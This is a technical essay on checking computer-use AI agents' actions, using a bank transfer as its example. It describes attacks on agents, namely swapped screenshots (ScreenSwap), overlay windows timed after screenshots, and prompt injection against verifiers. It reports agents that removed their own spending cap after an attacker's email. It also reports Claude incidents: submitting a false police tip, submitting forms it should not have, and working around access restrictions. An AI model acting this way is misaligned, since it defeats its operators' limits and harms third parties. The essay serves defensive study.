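vWitness adds only about 1,100 lines of its own code, but with the hypervisor and the software libraries, the operator has to trust about 750,000. He also needs uncompromised hardware and a clean installation. If an attacker controls the hypervisor, vWitness, Gyrus and Not-a-Bot all fail. IntegriScreen would still work, because its checks run on the phone, but the operator then has to trust the phone's operating system and text recognition.

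| System | Where the check runs | What has to agree | Part of the page it checks for false labels | Needs the server's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-Bot | Beneath the host's operating system | The request and the time of the last key press or mouse activity | None | Yes |
| Gyrus | Beneath the host's operating system | The text boxes and the outgoing request | None | No |
| vWitness | Beneath the host's operating system | The page and its specification; the typed values and the request | Whole page | Yes |
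| IntegriScreen | On the phone | The form and its specification; the phone's reading and the request | Inside the border | Yes |

vWitness can also run a genuine check on the wrong computer. Shuang and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised operating system could send the operator's logged-in session to a thief who has his own copy of vWitness. The thief could fill in the form for 2,500 euros and get a valid signature, because everything on his screen would be correct. To prevent this, the bank would have to link each customer to a particular installation of vWitness, just as it would have to link Jana Novak's payer to a particular phone.

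## When an AI agent, not a person, enters the input

IntegriScreen and vWitness accept a change to a form only while a person appears to be typing, and both assume that the person intends the input. When an agent enters the input, no one is typing, and the input may not be what the user intends.

Both systems would reject the agent's first entry because there are no hands at the keyboard. If their designers dropped that requirement, malicious software could edit the form at any time, and its edits would look the same as the agent's.

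The time limits are easier to deal with. IntegriScreen requires two seconds on each field, and an agent program can fill one in within milliseconds, so the program has to wait. For an amount and an account number, this adds four seconds, which hardly matters to an agent that already takes several seconds over each step.

Losing the person who watches the field is more serious, because IntegriScreen relies on users to notice changes to what they are typing. An agent receives a screenshot after it has typed, so it misses any change that the host makes and reverses before the screenshot. The operator is unlikely to do better, because few people would watch a screen for the length of a long task to catch one wrong digit. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, reports roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations on a set of long computer tasks.

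The text on the screen also stops being evidence of what the operator wants, because he no longer types it himself. If the agent types 250, it derived that number from his instruction, the web page and any text that an attacker planted there. A match between the screen and the bank's order then shows that the bank received what the agent entered, which may not be what the operator wanted.

If the agent works in a browser in a data centre, there may be no physical screen for the phone to film. Software run by the company that provides the browser would then have to do the phone's job, and the operator would have to trust that company.

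### The visual confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone else. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, apply the idea to agents that act on a mistaken view of the screen. Let *s*′ be the screenshot that the model receives and *a* = *f*(*s*′) the click that it chooses. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

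*e*ₐ ≠ *e*ₚ,

where *e*ₐ is the element at those coordinates on the real display and *e*ₚ is the element that the model meant to click. The agent has the authority to click on either, so access controls do not object.

Liu and colleagues name three causes. The model may misjudge where an element is, a compromised agent program may alter the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen may change between the screenshot and the click.

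To demonstrate the altered screenshot, the researchers built a dashboard for a security team, with a harmless "Acknowledge Alert" button and a restricted one labelled "Admin: Reset Credentials". Their attack, ScreenSwap, swaps the images of the two buttons in the screenshot. A model choosing where to click to acknowledge an alert then gives the coordinates of the admin button. The swap takes eight lines of code, plus about 30 to find the buttons, and leaves no odd pixels because both images are genuine. The demonstration used a script instead of an AI model. The script clicked where a deceived model would have clicked, and the dialog for resetting credentials opened.

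Their defence examines each click before the computer carries it out, using two channels:

- The image channel cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted elements.
- The text channel compares the model's stated reasoning with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous actions.

In the basic version, the check blocks the click if either channel finds a closer match on the restricted side. It takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip.

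The largest test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each, Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, making 1,040 cases. The best way of combining the channels caught 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8 percent of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are justified, was 0.915.

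The image channel does not help with buttons that look the same whether the action is harmless or not. In 20 cases with buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", it caught none of the dangerous actions, while the text channel caught them all. A bank's "Confirm" button is of this kind, so checking the payment to Jana Novak would depend on the text channel. That channel works when the model's reasoning openly describes something dangerous, such as sending stolen passwords, but if the model has misread an account number, its reasoning will describe an ordinary payment. Liu and colleagues also state that the check cannot detect harm in typed text, so it would not catch a wrong amount or payee.

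### Whose screenshot does the check read?

The defence receives a screenshot with every click, and how well it protects against ScreenSwap depends on where the screenshot comes from. If a compromised agent program supplied the swapped version, the area around the click would show "Acknowledge Alert", and the image channel would approve the click. In the dashboard test, the image channel recognised the admin button, so it must have been reading the real display.

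An investigator would face the same problem later, because the click in the log would be consistent with the altered screenshot stored beside it. Liu and colleagues point out that the discrepancy can be seen only if someone also recorded the authentic screen.

A camera could supply that recording, which is probably the strongest reason to point one at an agent's screen. If only the agent program is compromised, the operating system could do the same job more cheaply by taking its own screenshot, which would also capture the exact pixels.

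The reasoning text is harder to secure. It reaches the check through the agent program, which can attach a harmless explanation to any click.

### How often models miss in late 2026

Liu and colleagues argue that an attack of this kind would pass for an ordinary mistake because, they say, agents miss their target in 56.7 percent of actions. They cite *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of computer tasks, but the figure appears to be the share of whole tasks that failed. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best single model in that study, completed 43.3 percent of the tasks, so it failed 56.7 percent. It averaged 20 steps per task, and a failed task may contain one bad click or none.

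Both kinds of figure have improved greatly since. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent of tasks on a benchmark from the same family. The usual test for clicks alone is ScreenSpot-Pro, where models must locate small elements in professional software. The best specialised model that Liu and colleagues cite scored 43.6 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI published scores, without extra tools, of 76.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

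A model with 92.7 percent accuracy still misses about one target in 14, although a bank's large buttons should be easier to hit than the icons in engineering software. A wrong click on a payment page is now unusual enough to investigate, so an attacker can no longer count on it going unnoticed.

Better models also change the value of the check. In the check's largest test, three quarters of the clicks were wrong, so nearly all the alarms were correct. The table applies the same detection rates to 1,000 clicks by a model that is right 92.7 percent of the time. The comparison is reasonable because the 260 screenshots came from ScreenSpot-Pro, though a real model's errors may be harder to spot than simulated ones.

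| | Test by Liu and colleagues | 1,000 clicks at 92.7% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clicks | 780 | 73 |
| Wrong clicks blocked | 682 | 64 |
| Correct clicks blocked | 29 of 260 | 104 of 927 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 96% | 38% |
| F1 score | 0.915 | 0.53 |

With such a model, most alarms would be false. A run of ten correct clicks would pass without a false alarm only about 30 percent of the time (0.888¹⁰). The check would need far fewer false alarms to be practical for everyday use.

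### Screens that change before the click

A more accurate model doesn't help if the screen changes between the screenshot and the click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found an average of 6.51 seconds, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. If the model returns several actions at once, the later ones are based on a screenshot that is even older by the time they run.

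Xu's attacker is an ordinary program running under the same user account, without administrator rights. In one attack, the program prepares a hidden window and raises it over a shop's "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude's click landed on the attacker's window in all 45 trials. The attack succeeded in 57.8 percent of trials with GPT-4o and in none with Qwen3.6-plus, but only because those two models clicked slightly lower on the page. An attacker who knew where they tend to click could move the window there.

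In another attack, the program activates a transparent layer inside the web page. The page looks the same, but a click on "Place Order" now sends the form to the attacker. The attack succeeded in all 45 trials with Claude.

The proposed defence takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and cancels the action if any of three comparisons fails:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click with the same square in the earlier screenshot.
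2. It counts how many pixels have changed elsewhere, and objects if they exceed 0.2 percent.
3. It looks for new windows with suspicious titles, such as "security" or "warning".

This adds less than a tenth of a second. It stopped all 180 attacks that used a visible window and raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, though 30 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent. It intervened in only one of 45 trials with the transparent layer, and only because of an unrelated flicker. A camera would also miss this attack, because the transparent layer does not change the light from the monitor.

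The 0.2 percent threshold can also miss a changed payment amount. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, it allows about 4,100 pixels to change, and an extra zero in the amount field takes up perhaps 160. A change from 250 to 2,500 would therefore pass unless the field is within 80 pixels of the "Confirm" button. Xu tested windows and overlays but not edited numbers. A phone that reads the form's text could catch the extra zero if the zero stayed on the screen long enough.

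Xu's visible attack would also give a camera plenty of time to react, even on a phone from 2020. The malicious window appeared one second after the screenshot, and the click came about three seconds later. A more sophisticated program might wait until the mouse pointer moved and show its window just before the click.

The page itself can cause the same trouble without any malware. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed while the agent was planning. The changes were of three kinds:

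- The layout changes, for example when a subscription window opens over a link.
- The data change. In one test, the agent should buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

Every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that select an element by its identity in the page's code, rather than by its coordinates, often coped with a changed layout. They still bought at the wrong price, because the button was correct and only the number beside it had changed.

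Jiang and colleagues also built a defence that uses browser functions to log changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes while the model computes its next action. If the log contains anything relevant when the agent is about to act, the defence cancels the action and alerts the user. This reduces the time in which a change could go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The defence can detect changes in the page's code that leave no visible trace, a capability Xu recommends adding to a visual check. But it runs inside the browser, so an attacker who controls the host can switch it off. A page with a live exchange rate could also trigger it constantly.

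### What a camera misses when software types

A camera can film both a person's finger pressing a key and the new character on the screen, but when an agent enters the key, the camera can film only the character because the event starts inside the computer. In the ScreenSwap demonstration, for example, a small utility inserted mouse events directly into the system that manages the display.

Many different inputs produce the same picture. The digits 250 look identical whether the agent typed them, pasted them or ran a script that set the field. Pressing Enter can submit a form without moving the pointer. Some agents never use the pointer, because browser automation software activates the chosen element for them. The camera films the confirmation page only after the bank has received the order.

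A camera also can't establish who produced an input. The digits might come from the agent, from malware or from an operator who reached over to help. Jones and colleagues consider the lack of any record of an input's source a basic flaw of today's agents, and warn that it undermines incident investigations.

An independent input record, a log of every click and keystroke kept by something other than the agent program, would fill part of this gap. The operating system could keep the log, which would protect against a compromised agent program but not a compromised host. If the agent works inside a virtual machine, the software that simulates the machine's keyboard can keep the log outside the machine, where malware inside cannot reach it. For a browser in a data centre, the provider would have to keep the log. A recorder on the keyboard cable would not capture the agent's keystrokes, because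 they never travel through that cable.

### Five ways the transfer can go wrong

The table applies these three kinds of evidence to the transfer. In every case but the last, the operator has given the phone the correct details, 250 euros to the account ending in 4417, by a route that avoids the host. In the last case, he has instead given the agent a more open instruction, to settle his debt to Jana Novak. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the bank carries out the payment. The bank sends the phone a copy of the order and waits for an answer. If it sent only a statement the next day, every "before" in the last column would become "after".

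| What goes wrong | Camera | Independent input record | Bank's copy of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altered screenshot.** The agent program swaps the pictures of two saved payees, and the model selects the account ending in 9052 | Before: the real form shows 9052 | Before, but only with a genuine picture of what was at those coordinates | Before: account 9052 |
| **Misplaced click.** The agent types 2,500 by mistake, tries to click "Back" and hits "Confirm" | Before: 2,500 on the form, which the agent might still correct. After: the confirmation page | Before, if the recorder can hold back the click and has a genuine picture | Before: 2,500 euros |
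| **Late page change.** The page adds an express fee of 15 euros after the screenshot | Before, if the fee is visible for long enough | Nothing: the agent clicks "Confirm" as planned | Before: the fee |
| **Host submits other values.** The form shows the right payment, but the bank receives 2,500 euros for 9052 | Nothing on its own | Nothing on its own | Before: 2,500 euros, account 9052 |
| **Truthful display of an unwanted action.** The agent pays Jana Novak 250 euros that the operator has already given her in cash | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

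Comparing the phone's reading of the screen with the order the bank receives, as IntegriScreen does, would catch only a host that submits values different from those on the screen. With the altered screenshot, the misplaced click and the express fee, the screen and the order match, but both are wrong. The phone can detect these errors only because it has the operator's request.

The bank's copy also exposes every error that the camera does. A camera is therefore most useful with services that act immediately, without sending a copy first. With these services, the phone needs its own way to stop the agent, and it has very little time to do so, since the wrong amount may appear only moments before the agent submits the form.

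The input record mainly helps explain an error. If the record contains "250" and the bank received 2,500, something on the host changed the order. If the record contains "2500", the agent or its program is the more likely cause, though a compromised host could have hidden a digit on the screen and induced the agent to type an extra one. The distinction could matter to an operator whose bank holds him responsible for the agent's mistakes.

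### Sending all input through the second device

If the phone supplied the agent's clicks and keystrokes itself, it would have a complete record of them. The handheld organiser that controlled a home computer from a public terminal worked in this way for human users. No published system appears to do it for an agent, so the following design is a sketch that nobody has tested:

1. The phone photographs the host's screen and sends the picture to the model over its own mobile connection.
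2. The model returns its actions to the phone, which records them.
3. Just before each click, the phone photographs the screen again and checks that the target has not changed.
4. The phone sends the click or the text to the host, posing as an ordinary wireless keyboard and mouse.
5. The host's operating system ignores input from every other source.

The agent program now runs on the phone, so a compromised program on the host can no longer swap buttons in the screenshot or substitute its own click. The phone can also detect visible last-minute changes to the screen, because it controls when the click happens. If a click lands in the wrong place, the phone has the coordinates and the picture they refer to.

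A fully compromised host defeats the design at the last step, because it can ignore the phone's keystrokes and send the bank something else. The home computer in the earlier system could reject false input because it was trustworthy, but here the suspect machine would have to check itself. The bank could require payment details signed by the phone, but then the signature would provide the protection, regardless of who did the typing.

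The arrangement also makes the second device less independent. An attacker who misleads the model with text on a web page influences what the phone does, and a fault in the agent program affects the machine that should be checking it. A separate recorder between the agent's computer and the host would avoid this. It would have no AI model and only log and forward the input, so its code could be much simpler.

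Agents also don't always use a keyboard and mouse. In the benchmark by Jia and colleagues, they could also call software tools, such as one that installs an add-on in a single step instead of at least four. With these tools, OpenAI's o3 completed 20.4 percent of the tasks within 15 steps, up from 8.3 percent. An operator who forced everything through a simulated keyboard would lose this advantage, but allowing the tools would make the record incomplete.

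### Unintended actions on real websites

Incidents at Anthropic in 2026 illustrate how a screen can truthfully display an unwanted action. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on October 9, 2026, includes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

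In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

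The published accounts mention no altered screenshot, stray click or tampering on the way to the server. The site kept its copy of the tip for 81 days before anyone told the police, and nothing in that copy showed that an AI model had made up the tip. An input record would have contained the same words, and a camera would have filmed a properly completed form.

There may not have been a screen to film. Fortune describes Claude filling out a form on a web page, which it could have done by clicking on a rendered page or through a program that reads the page's code and sends the fields directly. Some of the other incidents involved a tool that can fetch web pages without displaying them. The false tip is good evidence that agents take unwanted actions that every record shows accurately, but it is not a confirmed case of such an action on a visible screen.

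Checking the tip against the instruction would not have helped much either. Claude had been free to choose its own tasks, so there was no list of expected values. An operator who asks a shopping agent to buy a present for his sister is in a similar position.

In another, simpler case, Claude submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. A machine can enforce such a limit without understanding the form. A recorder that held back clicks on submit buttons, or a network filter that blocked outgoing forms, could have prevented the submission. A camera would have revealed it only when the next page appeared.

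Newer models take unwanted actions less often. On computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate was 22.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 18.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 2.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Even 2.4 percent would be high for an agent with access to a bank account, although ordinary tasks should provoke fewer failures.

A barrier also has to cover every route to the action. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. An agent that cannot click a submit button might send the form with a script. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

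## Using an AI model to read and judge the screen

IntegriScreen could check a form only if the bank had supplied a layout specification for it. A vision-language model, an AI model that accepts pictures as well as text, can read a new form without one. For example, it can find the amount and the account number in a photograph of a transfer page.

That replaces only part of the specification, which also guarded against false labels. The bank still has to supply either the correct wording or a copy of the order it received.

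A model on the second device could transcribe the screen and judge whether the agent's actions fit the operator's task. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests whether agents' answers rest on what appeared on their screens, supports separating these two jobs. One model turns each screenshot into text, and a judge works from the text. A judge working from raw screenshots must either shrink them to fit them all in, which loses small print, or view a few at a time, which loses context. The same judge model did substantially worse with raw images, especially on long runs. However, a judge working from text can't correct transcription errors.

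### Transcribing the screen

A small model can read photographed screens well. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has only 0.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and its text error rate on such photographs is 4.5 percent. Cui and colleagues measured error rates of 6.8 percent for Qwen3-VL, which has 235 billion parameters, and 8.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

*CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen et al., 2026) tested 17 general-purpose models on ten kinds of document, including screens. Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 scored highest on screens, at about 86 out of 100. The best of the four models small enough to run on a user's own device scored 72. The benchmark mixes transcription with harder tasks, so these scores don't measure reading alone. Some models replaced characters with similar-looking ones, and some read values correctly but put them under the wrong heading. On a page that lists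 several payees, either mistake could make the wrong account look right.

Account numbers are harder to read than ordinary text because a model can't predict them from context. The closest published test is in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), which had models find random 10-character product identifiers in documents. Systems that transcribed the page with a separate text-recognition program mostly did best, scoring 96.1 percent with docTR and 86.4 percent with Tesseract. Most models that worked directly from the image did worse, and the weakest scored 35.3 percent.

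A German IBAN, the standard European form of account number, has 22 characters. If 96.1 percent were the chance of reading ten characters correctly, and errors were independent, the chance of reading all 22 would be

0.961^(22/10) ≈ 0.92,

so about one account number in twelve would contain an error. Fortunately, every IBAN includes two check digits, which always reveal a single wrong digit. The phone could then take another photograph. The check digits don't reveal a thief's account, because its number is valid too.

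A model that rereads the same picture often repeats its mistake. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), a model that had misread part of a screen misread it again in 84.6 percent of cases, even with a setting that made its output more random. Newer agents still struggle with digits. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which uses scanned financial records, found that misread digits were the most common failure for seven of the ten agents tested.

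Small text is also hard for models to read. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, collected 8,398 blurred or low-resolution images from real videos and found that current models consistently read them poorly. Their own model matched much larger ones overall and beat them on text of 20 pixels or less. If a monitor 1920 pixels wide fills three quarters of the width of a phone photograph 3840 pixels wide, a digit 12 pixels tall on the monitor is 18 pixels tall in the photograph. It is only 9 pixels tall if the phone records video at half that width. Hawkeye gets some of its accuracy from context, which can help it fill in a blurred word but not a blurred account number.

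Models can also miss text that people read easily. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested people and six recent models on images that each contained two overlapping texts. People could read both, but the models usually reported only one. On a payment page, a difference like this would break the same-view assumption.

### Checking the result against the task

The nearest published design to an AI watcher is TaskVM, a system that Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built to check an agent's work in several applications. It describes a task in three parts, which for the transfer might be:

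- **Desired:** a new payment of 250 euros to Jana Novak's account ending in 4417.
- **Preserve:** the operator's monthly rent payment and list of saved payees, which must stay as they are.
- **Observed:** what the bank's pages currently show.

The task is complete only if the observed state satisfies both of the others:

Valid ⟺ (S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve).

A separate model, the verifier, checks fresh screenshots and requires visible evidence that the agent made the change. Otherwise, an agent asked to send Jana Novak 250 euros could do nothing and point to an identical payment the operator made last month. The verifier also checks that the protected fields still show the same values, but it can check only fields that someone listed and that appear on the screen.

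The verifier has no access to the agent's reasoning or prompts, and the agent can't close a task by declaring it finished. But both models get their screenshots through the same software connection to the screen, so a compromised agent program could give both of them the same false screenshot. A phone with its own camera would avoid this problem.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks in simulated applications, using GPT-5.6 Sol throughout.

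| | TaskVM | Agent that acts directly | Agent that plans first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed every check | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Average share of checks passed | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Total running time | 5 h 33 min | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 52 min |
| Calls to the model | 1,126 | 1,361 | 1,031 |

The ordinary agents often failed in ways that a verifier should catch. One tended to stop before a web page had saved its changes, and the other altered neighbouring fields. But TaskVM's lead of three tasks in 36 could easily be chance, and the comparison doesn't separate the verifier's contribution from TaskVM's other parts. None of the three systems passed any of the three tasks that involved irreversible actions. Yang and colleagues count completed financial settlements as irreversible, so payments fall into the category with the worst results.

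They also asked 37 people to supervise recorded agent runs through TaskVM and through a chat window. Participants trusted TaskVM more, rating it 5.54 out of 7 compared with 4.36 for the chat window. But when they had to intervene, they got the right result in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each. An operator could likewise trust a watcher more without getting better at correcting the agent.

### How reliable are AI judges?

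Larger studies have tested models as judges of completed runs. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 1,019 agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 percent of the time. On 284 especially difficult runs it scored 69.7 percent, about the same as a judge that rejected every run would have. Two thirds of all the errors came from accepting an unfinished task.

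The judges relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots. When Sun and colleagues removed the text describing the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7 percent of the verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed only 5 to 7 percent. A phone that films the screen doesn't receive the agent's account, so it is less exposed to false claims of success. But it also lacks useful information, since judges without that text were 7.2 percentage points less accurate on average.

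In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice small departures from an instruction. They recorded people doing desktop tasks and paired each recording with a similar instruction that it did not satisfy. In one pair, the instruction specified a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed a pentagon. On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0 percent of the mismatches but accepted only 71.8 percent of the correct runs.

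Judges did worst when the agent completed the requested task but also did something unrequested. An agent that paid Jana Novak but also ticked "repeat monthly" would be making this kind of mistake. The best judge rejected the run and named the side effect as the reason in only 24.1 percent of such cases. Judges that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than guessing, so a photograph of the confirmation page is not enough to verify a long task.

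Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra or later models, which may judge better. The transfer to Jana Novak hardly needs an AI model to judge it, because the phone can compare the amount and account number with the operator's request. Judgement matters when the instruction is open-ended, such as to settle a debt or choose a present.

### A watcher that repeats the agent's mistakes

Suppose the bank's page lists two saved payees, with accounts ending in 4417 and 4471. The agent misreads 4471 as 4417 and selects the wrong payee. A watcher built on a similar model may make the same mistake and report that the selection matches the operator's request.

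If the agent makes this mistake in 2 percent of transfers and the watcher independently makes it at the same rate, one wrong payment gets through in every 2,500 transfers. If the watcher instead repeats 84.6 percent of the agent's mistakes, which is the rate at which the model above failed on a second reading, one gets through in every 59. TaskVM used the same model for the agent and the verifier, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two does not rule out shared failures.

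Choosing a watcher from a different company might reduce shared errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which favours a different company, but also that accurate models share more errors than weak ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. None of these studies is about reading screens.

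Sun and colleagues tested judges of computer use and found that a majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point better than the best judge alone. In 99 percent of runs, at least one of the judges they pooled was right, but they could not tell which one from a vote.

Shared errors are also hard to measure without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) estimates a minimum by counting the contradictions that several models have in common. This method misses consistent mistakes because they produce no contradictions. If two models always read 4471 as 4417, for example, that error would not be counted.

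The safest remedy for a payment is to take one side of the comparison from the bank's copy of the order instead of from a picture. That copy arrives as text, so an ordinary program can detect that 4471 and 4417 differ.

### Instructions on the screen, and exact matching

A vision-language model receives its instructions and the text on the screen in one input, so it may treat some of the screen text as an instruction. An attacker who can place text on a web page can use this to target the verifier as well as the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. TaskVM's isolation doesn't prevent this attack, because the verifier reads the same screen as the agent.

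Peng and colleagues found that leading models varied considerably in how well they coped with distracting text and misleading marks in images, but the study tested accuracy, not attacks on a model supervising a screen.

A designer can limit the damage from text injected into the page by restricting what the model may return. If the model may return only an amount and an account number, the injected text can't make it approve anything. An ordinary program checks the format and compares the values with the operator's request. Injected text could still make the model report false values.

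Exact text matching uses a conventional text-recognition program to transcribe the characters and another program to compare them with the expected ones. Neither program follows instructions, so an attacker can't command them through text on the screen, but can still distort characters to cause a misreading. Conventional programs also stay closer to the displayed text. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) tested five vision-language models and two conventional systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic with altered characters. All five models strayed further from the displayed text than either conventional system did. In a payment check, the same kind of error could hide a changed digit.

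Text recognition with exact matching makes mistakes on photographs and can't interpret what the text means. The older system PP-StructureV3 got 20.4 percent of the text wrong on photographed screens. Exact matching treats "EUR 250" and "250,00 €" as different unless someone writes a rule to match them, and it can't tell that a new sentence on the page announces a fee.

The two methods could work together, with exact matching used to check the amount and account number and a model used to look for anything unexpected elsewhere on the page. If the model could stop a payment but never approve one, injected text could at worst suppress a warning or block a legitimate transfer.

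### Delay, cost and privacy

TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, while the agent that acted directly took four. Yang and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the extra time came from verification. Their verifier takes screenshots at intervals, so it can miss a pop-up that lasts less than a second. For a payment, most of the checking could wait until the agent was about to click "Confirm", but the watcher would have to finish before the click.

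In the study by Lù and colleagues, judging a whole run with one of the three best models cost between $0.40 and $0.66. Sun and colleagues supplied only five screenshots per run, which reduced the cost to about $0.10 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.04 with GPT-5.5. That is a small cost for checking a payment of 250 euros, but a $0.04 check after each of 100 steps would cost $4.

Sending the pictures can be a bigger obstacle. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judging a long run meant sending up to hundreds of screenshots, about 500 megabytes, in one request, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it. A phone uploading at 20 megabits per second would take more than three minutes to send that much.

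Processing on the phone avoids the upload, but reading the screen there is easier than judging it. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the text-reading model PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 needs about 0.45 gigabytes of memory, while OS-Shepherd-9B needs about 4.5. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B as a judge that runs cheaply on a user's own hardware. It scored 60.2 percent on their difficult runs, nearly ten percentage points below the best commercial model.

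*HIDAgent* (2026) describes a toolkit that lets an agent on one computer read another device's screen and operate that device from outside, much like the phone-based design sketched earlier. The toolkit controls the other device but does not check it. One version does all its processing locally with Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter model that would need about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones can spare. Both this version and one that used Claude struggled with large desktop screens.

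Local processing also protects privacy. A camera aimed at a monitor records everything on it, including account balances, private messages and one-time passwords, and may capture people reflected in the glass. If the phone itself transcribes the form, it can delete the picture and keep only the amount and account number.

With remote processing, the pictures go to the company that runs the watcher. The agent's own provider usually receives screenshots already, so a watcher from the same provider exposes little more than what the camera catches around the browser window. A watcher from another provider lets a second company see the operator's bank account. The operator may also gain little independence from it, if *Agreement Overstates Evidence* is right about judges.

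## Confirming the action on the second device's own display

A camera or an AI watcher has to work from a picture of the host's screen, but a second device doesn't need one if it receives the payment details by another route and displays them itself. The operator then reads 250 euros and the account ending in 4417 on his phone and approves the payment there. Security engineers call this aim "what you see is what you sign", meaning that an approval must cover exactly what the person approving it was shown.

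### Codes that depend on the payment

Early online banks asked for a one-time code at login or before a payment. The code showed that the customer had the right list or token, but it worked for any payment. Malware could wait until the customer typed the code and then use it to pay someone else. In the mailing-list post *IBM Zurich Research Laboratory Internet Transaction Security*, Koontz (2008) passed on a warning from the Swiss security office MELANI that two-factor login offers no protection once malware has infected the customer's computer.

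Banks responded with transaction codes, which a device computes from the payment details and a secret key, as in the protocol by Basin and colleagues. An attacker who guesses a six-digit code has one chance in a million of being right. European rules require banks to block the customer's access after at most five failures in a row, so an attacker who uses all five guesses has about one chance in 200,000.

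Other banks generate the code themselves and send it to the customer with the amount and the payee. This works only if the customer reads the details, not just the code, and the agent can't read the message. Breckenridge and colleagues tested agents that had access to their user's email and a cryptocurrency wallet with a $10 spending cap. Raising the cap required a code sent by email. An attacker's message in the inbox led agents built on seven of ten models to fetch the code and remove their own cap at least once in 50 runs. The Claude models in the test never did so. The wallet's provider, Circle, now warns customers not to give agents access to their email.

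### IBM's ZTIC

Researchers at IBM in Zurich built a device that shows the payment without requiring any change at the bank. Weigold, Baentsch and colleagues (2008), in *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel*, introduced it as ZTIC, a USB stick with a small display. Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues describe how it handles a payment:

1. A small program on the computer sends all traffic between the browser and the bank through the stick.
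2. The stick has its own encrypted connection to the bank. The computer relays this traffic but can't alter it unnoticed.
3. The stick scans the traffic for sensitive operations such as transfers, and lets everything else through.
4. When it finds a transfer, it holds the request and displays the important details.
5. The customer presses OK or Cancel on the stick, which sends the request only after OK.

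Baentsch and colleagues call the stick "a window to the server". If malware has changed the payment to 2,500 euros for the account ending in 9052, the customer sees those details on the stick, whatever the monitor shows.

ZTIC would suit a computer-use agent well, though nobody appears to have tried this. The agent could fill in the bank's form, because the stick examines the resulting request in the same way whether a person or a program clicked. The operator would only have to read the stick's display and press a button. However, the stick must recognise a transfer in the bank's traffic, so a redesign of the bank's website could require new software on the stick.

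Weigold and Hiltgen (2011), in *Secure confirmation of sensitive transaction data in modern Internet banking services*, added lists of approved payees, so that customers confirm only some transactions. But if Jana Novak is on the list and the bank doesn't limit the amount, an agent could send her 2,500 euros by mistake without anyone being asked to confirm the payment.

### What European law requires

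The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) made the link between code and payment a legal requirement, called dynamic linking. Under Article 5, the bank must tell the customer "the amount of the payment transaction" and who will receive the money. The code must be specific to both, and "any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process.

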